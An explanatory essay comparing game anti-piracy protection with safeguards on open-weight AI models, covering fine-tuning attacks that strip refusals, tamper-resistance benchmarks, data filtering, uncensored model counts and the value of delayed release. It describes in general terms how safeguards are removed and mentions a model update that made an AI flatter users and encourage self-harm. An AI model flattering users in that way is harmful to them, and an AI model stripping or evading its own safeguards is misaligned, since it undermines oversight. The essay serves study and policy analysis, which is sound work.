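Like game publishers, some AI companies lose control of their product once customers have it. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists mainly of billions of numbers called weights, which developers set by training the model on text. Most leading companies keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model over the internet. A released model's weights are on the user's own machine, so its developer faces the same man-at-the-end attacker as Denuvo.

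### Two things to protect

A company that ships a model inside an app or a device may want to keep the weights secret so that competitors can't copy them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes three techniques that could help. The first ties the model to particular secure hardware, much as Denuvo's ticket ties a game to one computer. The second keeps part of the model on the company's server, but attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part, and researchers don't know how much harder it would be to reconstruct a large one. The third encrypts the model in a way that still lets it process encrypted requests, but so far it works only for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than large open models.

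The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, so they aren't secret. The developer may still want to protect the model's safeguards, which are meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. When secret weights leak, the company mainly loses money, but a model without safeguards may help somebody build a weapon or break into computers.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check requests and answers with separate filters, ban users who misuse it, and withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released an update that made one of its models flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, then went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, according to Casper and colleagues, people were downloading more than three million times a month. Users of such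 a model can also switch off any separate filter that comes with it, so only safeguards built into the weights have a chance of lasting.

The *International AI Safety Report 2025* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones and described the techniques for reducing their risks as immature.

### Why researchers count effort instead of weeks

Researchers usually measure a safeguard's durability by how much fine-tuning, or further training, it withstands before the model helps with harmful tasks again. They count this training in steps, and in each step the computer processes a batch of examples and adjusts the model's weights slightly. They also count the examples, the computing time or the cost.

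Calendar time is a poor measure of how well a model's safeguards hold up, because it also depends on when somebody starts work on removing them and how many machines they rent. Like a game, a model may stay intact only because nobody has tried to alter it. Before releasing a model, a developer can also measure the effort needed to remove the safeguards, while it can still withhold the model, but it learns the date of the first altered version only when it is too late to act on it.

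*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares evaluating a model's safeguards to rating household safes. A safe rated TL-15 withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can learn from the rating how much work a particular kind of burglar would need to do to open the safe, but not when a burglar will come.

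Effort and calendar time are related by a simple sum. Suppose an attacker starts *w* hours after the release, spends *p* hours preparing and collecting training examples, and then needs *n* training steps on machines that complete *v* steps an hour. The altered version is ready after

*w* + *p* + *n* ÷ *v* hours

In *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), about 10,000 training steps on a fairly small model took about 17 hours on two high-end processors. At that speed, 500 steps take 50 minutes. If the attacker waits three days and prepares for two weeks, a safeguard that lasts 10,000 steps instead of 500 delays the altered version only from day 17 to day 18. Making the attacker spend longer on preparation can therefore add far more delay than making the training longer.

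The reverse engineers in the experiments had to do the work themselves, and human work is scarce and hard to speed up. A machine does much of the work of removing an AI model's safeguards, and an attacker can rent more machines. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

The amount of training in a step also depends on how many examples the step uses. A thousand steps with 16 examples each use as many examples as 250 steps with 64, so two studies that both report 1,000 steps may have tested quite different amounts of training.

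The same number of steps may also require less skill over time. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that tamper resistance depends largely on cost once an attacker has a model that can help with the engineering.

### Refusals under attack

Developers train most open-weight models to refuse harmful requests, but the weights still contain what the model needs to answer them. Denuvo similarly protects a complete game, so anyone who bypasses either safeguard gets full access to what it protects.

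A recent large test found no refusals that lasted. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had specially hardened, to nine kinds of tampering. For each combination of model and tampering, they tried 40 variations to find the most damaging one. A grading program then scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how far the model complied and how specific and convincing its answers were. Hossain and colleagues counted only variations that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth, because an attacker has little use for a model that agrees to everything but has lost its abilities.

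The worst-case score was above 0.74 for every model, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for those with seven or eight billion weights and no special hardening. Two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, did no better in a smaller trial. Even training on harmless material weakened refusals, so a company that adapts a model for its own business may damage the safeguards by accident.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models. None reliably withstood the attacks without making the model much less useful. After tuning, one defence cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weak attacker, who had at most 64 steps and mostly harmless training examples. But against a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 with every version of the two defences the researchers tuned. A developer who tests only against the weak attacker could easily think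 the problem is solved.

### The rise and fall of a durability claim

Durable safeguards had seemed closer in 2024, when Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues presented a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker who retrains the model and adjusted the weights so that the attacker would gain less from retraining.

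They tested it with multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark. The questions themselves are harmless but cover expert knowledge close to what someone would need for a weapon. Guessing gets 25% right, so a safeguarded model should score about that. The table shows biosecurity results, with scores after tampering averaged over 26 attacks that typically lasted 500 steps. RMU is an earlier method for suppressing dangerous knowledge.

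| Safeguard | Biosecurity score before tampering | Biosecurity score after tampering | General knowledge before tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% | 67.3% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 64.9% | 65.8% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% | 54.7% |

Tampering almost completely undid RMU, while TAR resisted it well on average but lowered the model's general knowledge score by nearly 13 points. But an average is a poor measure of a safeguard because an attacker needs only one attack that works, just as a publisher needs to worry about the fastest cracker. If one of the 26 attacks had restored the full 70.5% and the other 25 had reached only 33.8%, the average would still be 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR resisted some kinds of attack less well than others.

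Qi and colleagues tested TAR again, along with another safeguard, RepNoise. An earlier version of the TAR paper had claimed resistance to 5,000 steps. Two of the attacks it reported had failed completely, and a third had raised the biosecurity score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran the same three attacks five times each, shuffling the training examples differently each time. The original results were within the range they found, but the best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score.

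Chance matters because an attacker, like a cracker, can go back to the original files and try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

The measurements also depended on how the questions were asked. One version of the TAR model scored no better than guessing when Qi and colleagues used the benchmark's standard format, but above 45% when they used the model's usual chat format, so it still had the knowledge. TAR's developers released a corrected version without this weakness, but it often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74.4% for the original model.

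A later version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps instead of thousands, which is consistent with wider findings. According to Casper and colleagues, developers often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best result in tests by other researchers is several hundred steps. At the speed in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, that many steps take less than an hour and a half of computing. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that these methods may raise an attacker's costs in some cases.

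### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep dangerous knowledge from entering the model. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, one on the full collection of text and the others on versions without documents related to biological threats.

The researchers first searched every document for suspicious terms. Their strictest filter removed any document with at least two, or 8% to 9% of the collection. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the suspicious documents meant for the last part of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

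The filtered models performed as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, but did no better than guessing on the stricter of two biosecurity tests. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original WMDP biosecurity questions right, so in building their tests, O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

The filtered models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of threat-related biology text. Earlier safeguards had withstood less than a tenth as much training. Training on unrelated text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues had added to finished models for comparison.

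Filtering training data keeps knowledge out of a model, whereas refusals and Denuvo only restrict access to something that is still there. If a publisher left out a game's last chapter, removing the checks would not bring it back, and somebody would have to write it again. Likewise, an attacker who wants dangerous biology from a filtered model has to supply the biology. A publisher cannot protect a game this way, because paying customers need the last chapter too. A language model's developer can leave some knowledge out, but users with a legitimate need for it also lose it.

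This lengthens the attacker's preparation, which delays an attack more than extra training steps do. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, since anyone able to run 100 could easily run a few thousand more. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training material. The WMDP questions and the 24,453 documents that go with them cost more than $200,000 to produce, and dangerous material could be harder to obtain. But nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

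The filtered models could also use dangerous information included in a prompt. They did well on questions when O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific summary containing the answer. An additional safeguard prevented this, but no combination the researchers tried did so and also withstood further training. O'Brien and colleagues note, though, that a person who already has the right document may not need much help from a model.

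Filtering doesn't work for every kind of harm. It can remove precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but in other studies it did not reliably stop models from producing abuse or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such behaviour needs no particular knowledge, so a model can learn it from almost any data. Casper and colleagues add that it is unclear how well filtering can separate closely intertwined skills, such as attacking and defending computer networks.

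Like TAR's 5,000-step result, the 10,000-step result was reported by the people who built the safeguard, in this case the filter. They used models that were small and weak by the standards of the time, and they expect other attacks to recover more than theirs did. Larger models learn more from each document, so they might need stricter filtering.

### OpenAI's worst case

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI examined how dangerous the model could become without its safeguards, rather than how long the safeguards would last. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed the attacker would be an expert team with good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They played this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods.

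The experiment cut gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. As released, the model scored 0 on one set of long biology questions because it refused to answer them. By the end of the experiment, it scored higher than human experts. Some of that gain came from extra training in biology rather than from removing refusals, but testing only the released model would still have been badly misleading.

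Even the altered gpt-oss did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model is rated "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered model slightly outperformed o3 on one of four biology tests in OpenAI's own evaluation and did worse on the other three. The two were about equal on tests by the non-profit SecureBio. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is dated 5 August 2025, the day of the release.

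A developer running this kind of test assumes that somebody has already removed the safeguards, so it doesn't have to predict when that will happen. The test's weakness is that the result depends on the attacker's methods, which improve after the release while the published weights stay the same. OpenAI also had an interest in a result that allowed the release, although it went further than its competitors. Casper and colleagues know of no other leading open-weight model whose developer reported such a test before release. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that Meta, the developer of the Llama models, generally publishes no figures for its models' dangerous capabilities.

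Wallace and colleagues also reported that OpenAI used roughly half as much of several biology datasets in training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. This result is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, despite the apparent contradiction. If 1,000 documents mention a fact and the developer removes half, the model can still learn it from the other 500. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove every relevant document. They also compared models that differed only in their training text, whereas gpt-oss and o4-mini probably differed in many other ways.

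### How soon altered versions appear

People expected the safeguards on gpt-oss to fail quickly. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger thezvi doubted that any of the safety work would survive "two days of the internet working to remove it". This was a guess, and there are few reliable dates for when such safeguards failed.

The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026. On 31 August, a start-up began offering a version that no longer refused most of the requests the original did, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The original refusals therefore appear to have lasted 30 days at most, and perhaps less, because others may have published altered versions earlier. The start-up says its version keeps the original's abilities in reasoning and programming, but it has a commercial interest in that claim.

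The number of altered models suggests that safeguards on released models often don't last long. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 models on the hosting platform Hugging Face whose safeguards had been deliberately removed between January 2024 and March 2026, or about four a day. Many must be versions of the same originals, so the count doesn't measure how long any one model's safeguards lasted. Measuring that would require comparing each original's release date with the date of its first altered version, and including the originals that nobody altered, as with uncracked games.

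Other people then spread the altered models, much as FitGirl does with cracked games. They had published 8,164 compressed copies, more than two for each altered model, and three publishers accounted for 52% of them. Deleting one altered model therefore does little to remove its copies. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the platform removed a model marketed for cyberattacks, but in July had been hosting more than 6,500 models with labels indicating missing safeguards. This figure relies on labels, so it isn't directly comparable with the 3,471. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, an earlier survey of 8,608 model pages, found that the number of such models was growing.

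Many people alter models for reasons other than misuse. Jack Morris, a doctoral student, reworked the smaller gpt-oss model to behave more like a model without its final training, according to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b into a non-reasoning base*. The altered model answered faster and with fewer restrictions, and he published it for research and commercial use. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* examined 1,643 applications built on models without safeguards and classified a quarter as explicitly malicious.

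These public versions show when a model lost its refusals, but not when someone restored knowledge that its developer had filtered out. There is much less evidence about filtered knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their training text, but none had given precise details of what the filtering removed or how well it worked. Crackers also publish their work to become famous, while someone who restores a model's knowledge of biological weapons in order to use it has good reason to keep quiet.

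## When delay is worth having for a released AI model

A game publisher can value each week without a crack by the sales it protects, and an AI developer can value each week of working safeguards in much the same way, by the harm they prevent. Unlike game sales, though, that harm doesn't necessarily decline after release.

### Harm over time

Let *H* be all the harm that people would ever do with a model if it had no safeguards, and let *E* be the part that falls in the early weeks, while the safeguards still hold. The delay averts *E*. If defenders also use those weeks to prevent a share *a* of the later harm, then

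harm averted = *E* + *a* × (*H* − *E*)

The table applies this to a 12-week delay. The figures are illustrative, and the last column assumes that defenders prevent a quarter of the later harm.

| Harm without safeguards | Averted by the delay alone | Averted with defences built meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Runs evenly for 100 weeks | 12% | 34% |
| Halves every 6 weeks | 75% | 81% |
| Rises steadily from zero for 100 weeks | 1.4% | 26% |

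Delaying the crack prevents most of the harm on its own if the harm from a released model declines as quickly as game sales do. If the harm rises over time, the delay is worth very little unless defenders use the extra time.

Twelve weeks is also a generous assumption for how long safeguards on published weights last. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks. By 31 August, a start-up was offering a version with few refusals. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, the start-up needed only about three days. A three-day delay averts 5% of the harm if the rate of harm halves every six weeks, and 0.4% if the harm is spread evenly over 100 weeks. A longer delay has to come from something other than the safeguards, such as the developer publishing later.

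### Why harm might fall or rise

A model that can hack does less harm as people repair the software it can attack. If companies that make DNA to order screened their customers better, a model that can provide dangerous biological information could also do less harm.

A newer model can also make the old one irrelevant, because people who want to do harm will switch to it. This happens quickly in hacking. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research measured hacking tasks by how long a human would need for them, and found that the length of the tasks models could manage had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, it takes less than a year for the best model to be overtaken by one that can handle tasks four times as long. The old model's developer can count this as a fall in the harm done with its own model, but for a government the harm has only moved to another model.

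Other changes increase harm. More people learn to use a model, the computers it needs get cheaper, and others find ways to improve it. The improvements can be large. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as its predecessor GLM-5.2, whose weights were already public, and its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes every gain to later training. That training raised its score on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on real software flaws, from 24.4% to 54.4%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Z.ai wrote that the hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected. Somebody else with similar methods could presumably have improved the copies of GLM-5.2 that people had already downloaded in the same way. Even after testing a model before release, a developer therefore can't be sure how much harm the model could do a year later.

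### Where the comparison with games breaks down

Piracy losses consist of many small sums, so a protection that stops nine out of ten pirates saves about nine tenths of the money at risk. Some misuse of AI, such as fraud, may add up the same way. If so, even a safeguard that experts can easily remove is useful. Commey (2026) makes this point in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* with a mathematical model of release decisions. The model separates opportunistic misusers, whom a removable safeguard may deter, from sophisticated ones, who remove it.

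But a single sophisticated misuser might do more damage than all the opportunists together. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each week that somebody uses an unprotected model for a catastrophic attack. The chance of at least one attack in 100 weeks is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39%. If the crack is delayed by 12 weeks, the model is unprotected for the other 88, and the chance is still 36%.

Harmful breaks are also easier to notice in games than in AI models. A crack does little damage to sales until other people can download it, because a cracker who keeps it private costs the publisher at most one sale. But somebody who removes a model's safeguards in private can do all the harm they have planned without publishing anything, so the developer may never learn when the delay ended. The first public altered version shows only that the safeguards had been removed by then, and defenders who plan around its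 release date may be too late.

The biggest difference between games and AI models is whether the benefit of a delay lasts once the crack appears. A player who buys a game because there is no crack doesn't get the money back when one appears, so the publisher keeps most of the revenue it gains from the delay. Someone who wants to attack a hospital's network with a cracked model in January may wait and do it in April. The delay prevents the attack only if, by then, the attacker has given up, the police have caught them, or the hospital has improved its defences.

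If a share *p* of the early harm is merely postponed, the formula becomes

harm averted = (1 − *p*) × *E* + *a* × (*H* − *E* + *p* × *E*)

When all of it is postponed (*p* = 1), this reduces to *a* × *H*. In every row of the table, the delay averts 25% of the harm if defenders use it as assumed, and none if they don't. A publisher can profit from a twelve-week delay without doing anything during it, but for a dangerous AI model, most of the delay's value may depend on what people do with the time.

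### Time to adapt

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between the most advanced models acquiring a dangerous ability and that ability becoming widely available. The first models with the ability give everybody warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

Toner argues that the best AI models keep getting more expensive to build, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper very quickly. Something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later, she says. Keeping a dangerous ability from terrorists forever would therefore mean watching more and more people and machines. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large enough plot of land comes under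 suspicion.

She would rather use the buffer for defence. Her examples include helping the operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure rework their security, building the best AI into defensive software before attackers have it, screening DNA orders, and stockpiling protective equipment. She also supports limited measures to lengthen the buffer, such as the current practice of keeping the most advanced models private for months before comparable ones become openly available.

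*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides such measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its files. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), train them to recognise such emails (defence), and keep some false documents on its servers so that stolen files are worth less (remedy). These measures all take time to set up, but once in place they don't depend on the model's safeguards lasting. Bernardi and colleagues point out that society took decades to act on smoking after the dangers were widely understood.

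### How long the buffer is

The buffer for AI is much shorter than that. The research group Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Its previous estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch AI measured the gap for each day by finding the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model on an index of many benchmarks. When it required the open model to have the higher score, the gap grew to six months.

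The true gap may be longer. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, possibly because their developers optimise more aggressively for public ones. It also notes that companies with closed models don't always release their best ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the gap at 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

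Hacking ability matters more here than general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a most recent estimate, dated 16 October 2026, that open models are six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, with GLM-5.3 as the leading open model. That summer, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a slightly shorter gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, released in June, with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

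The two estimates use different tests and models, so they don't show that the gap has widened since the summer. Either way, after the release of a closed model with a new hacking ability, defenders have roughly half a year before an open model matches it.

### What defenders did with half a year

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to use such an interval in April 2026. It considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release and gave it to about 50 organisations to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model.

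Fixing flaws in other people's software went more slowly. Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. It reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them (14%) by the time of the update. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) pointed out how few flaws had been patched and objected that Anthropic had released too little detail for others to check its claims. Anthropic explained that the usual 90-day period for fixing reported flaws had only just begun and that it had probably missed some patches, but acknowledged that the maintainers were overloaded. In the harm formula, a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed adds nothing to *a*.

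Even a patch helps only the people who install it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was. In tests reported in Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), Mythos turned a patch for the core of Windows into a first demonstration attack within 31 minutes. By October, an open model, GLM-5.3, could do similar work. Epoch AI reported that the model had built working attacks, for about $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

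*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a patch takes 63 days to reach all its users, based on a software industry average. With Anthropic's two weeks for writing the patch, the total is 11 weeks. A 12-week delay would be just long enough to patch flaws that defenders found in the first few days.

Landolt and colleagues built a game-theoretic model of this race. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an attack, while the defender has to find the same flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. When both sides receive each new AI model at the same time, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to 0.34 with Mythos, because the attacker has fewer steps and finishes them sooner with a better model, while users install patches no faster. If only defenders have Mythos at first, the frequency falls back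 to 0.27. The best head start in their calculation is 168 days.

That number is sensitive to the assumptions behind it. It falls to 84 days if the two sides compete over one flaw instead of two. It also depends on the cost of delaying a release, which Landolt and colleagues could not observe, so they picked a value from the range in which the best head start is neither zero nor the maximum. A panel of AI-simulated experts estimated the models' abilities. Landolt and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot steal the new AI or get an equivalent from another company. Their qualitative result, that a delay for everybody is worth less than a delay for attackers alone, is more convincing.

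### Staged release

In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with a version of 124 million weights in February and ending with the full 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that this left time between releases to analyse risks and benefits. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI also hoped to give society time to adapt.

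When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it wrote that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It conceded that it could not know about every threat and that determined people could build a similar model. It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented misuse or GPT-2 was never dangerous enough to need one, because nobody released a similar model all at once for comparison. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, praised the gradual approach but asked in MIT Technology Review "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, replied to such doubts that the field would later need examples of how to handle riskier research, and that somebody had to create them.

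One clear advantage of staged release over a safeguard on published weights is that the developer can still change its mind. In August 2019, OpenAI wrote that misuse of the 774-million-weight version of GPT-2 could affect its plans for releasing the largest one.

This advantage lasts only as long as the developer keeps control of the weights. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The following year, Meta's Llama appeared online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request, as Bernardi and colleagues note.

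Z.ai's two weeks for GLM-5.3 were short even if nothing leaked. The company gave selected security partners early access and spent the time testing and strengthening its safeguards. Commey offers a formula for the chance that defenders with early access finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the public release:

*μ* ÷ (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*) × *τ*))

*τ* is the length of early access in years, *μ* is the rate at which defenders finish, and *λ* is the rate at which attackers find a substitute. In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders need an average of 0.4 years (*μ* = 2.5) and attackers just over a year (*λ* = 0.95). With those rates, two weeks of early access gives a 9% chance of success, and the 168 days from Landolt and colleagues' model gives 58%. If attackers need three months on average and defenders need two years, a full year of early access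 gives a chance of about 11%.

### Whether to release dangerous abilities at all

Some people think that no delay is long enough for the most dangerous abilities. Toner describes this position using a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to track advanced chips, lock down the weights of dangerous models and add technical safeguards. On this view, enough people want to cause mass death, existing defences will not reliably stop them, and one success could kill thousands or even millions. The earlier calculation supports part of this argument. When a single attack is catastrophic, a 12-week delay changes the odds very little, while never releasing the model removes its contribution to the risk completely.

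Withholding a model keeps its abilities from the public only if nobody else releases an equivalent. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* said the company would not make Mythos-level abilities generally available without much stronger safeguards, which as far as it knew no developer had. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they could release them without such safeguards. If that forecast is right, one company's refusal only delays public access to these abilities.

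Extending the refusal to everyone would require government action. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute warns how much effort this could require. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though such weapons depend on enriched uranium, a scarce physical material. Model weights would be harder to control because anyone can copy the file.

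Defenders of open release ask how much a new model adds to what attackers can already get, and the answer can change within months. In July, American and British government testers found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 could not take full control of the target in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites this as a sign that the threat may be overstated. But a month later, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the same benchmark, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3, and by the end of October Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks on Firefox.

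The benefits of open models are easier to demonstrate. According to AISI, users can run them without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on them because nobody can withdraw them. Open models also help defenders. Axios reports that the hosting platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards on American models blocked its requests.

Withholding an AI model may delay defenders more than attackers. Suppose attackers need six months on average to find a substitute, by theft or from another company, and small organisations trying to defend themselves need two years. In Commey's model, 14% of the attackers would still lack a substitute after one year, compared with 61% of the defenders. Releasing the AI model at that point would mostly help defenders. But if it were five times as useful for attack as for defence, attackers would gain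 slightly more (5 × 13.5 ≈ 68, against 61).

Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards did best in 44% of the combinations, early access for defenders followed by release in 31%, permanent control in 18%, and open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. Commey stresses that these percentages are not probabilities, and the share for permanent control ranged from 8% to 32% depending on how widely the assumptions varied. But every policy did best under some assumptions, so a general rule for or against open release is hard to defend.

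Whether to withhold a model's dangerous knowledge should depend on how long it takes to build defences. Companies with enough staff can patch much of their software in the half-year before open models catch up. New vaccines and better disease monitoring usually take longer, so the case for withholding knowledge of biological weapons is stronger. Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will succeed, and writes "I don't particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

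### Models shipped inside a product

The comparison with games works much better for a company that ships a model inside an app or device and wants to keep its weights secret, because the company keeps the revenue it earns during the delay and plans to replace the model soon.

A model's weights lose most of their value once competitors can download an equally good model for free. Epoch AI measured a lead of about four months, or 17 weeks, for general ability. If a model's lead lasts that long and is worth the same amount each week, 12 weeks of secrecy preserve 12 ÷ 17, or 71%, of that value. Models that fit on a phone are weaker than the best closed ones, and some may have free equivalents on the day they ship, in which case protecting their weights earns nothing. A model trained on a manufacturer's private data about its own machines might have no equivalent for three years, and 12 weeks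 of secrecy would then preserve only 8% of its value.

Protection can also deter competitors, though not crackers who enjoy a difficult target. A competitor that builds a product on stolen weights can be located and sued, and it has customers and money to lose. But it also has good reason to hide the copying, so the company that released the model may not find out about it.

As with games, the protection should end when it no longer protects much revenue, so that customers who keep an old device don't have to put up with it for years.

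Revenue is a poor guide to how much delay is worth when the released model could also do serious harm without its safeguards. A publisher has reason to buy as much delay as is worth having because it bears nearly all of its piracy losses, but an AI company bears only part of the harm its model does to other people. If breaking the protection would cause $10 million of harm a week and the company would have to pay for 5% of it, preventing a week of that harm is worth $500,000 to the company and $10 million to society as a whole.
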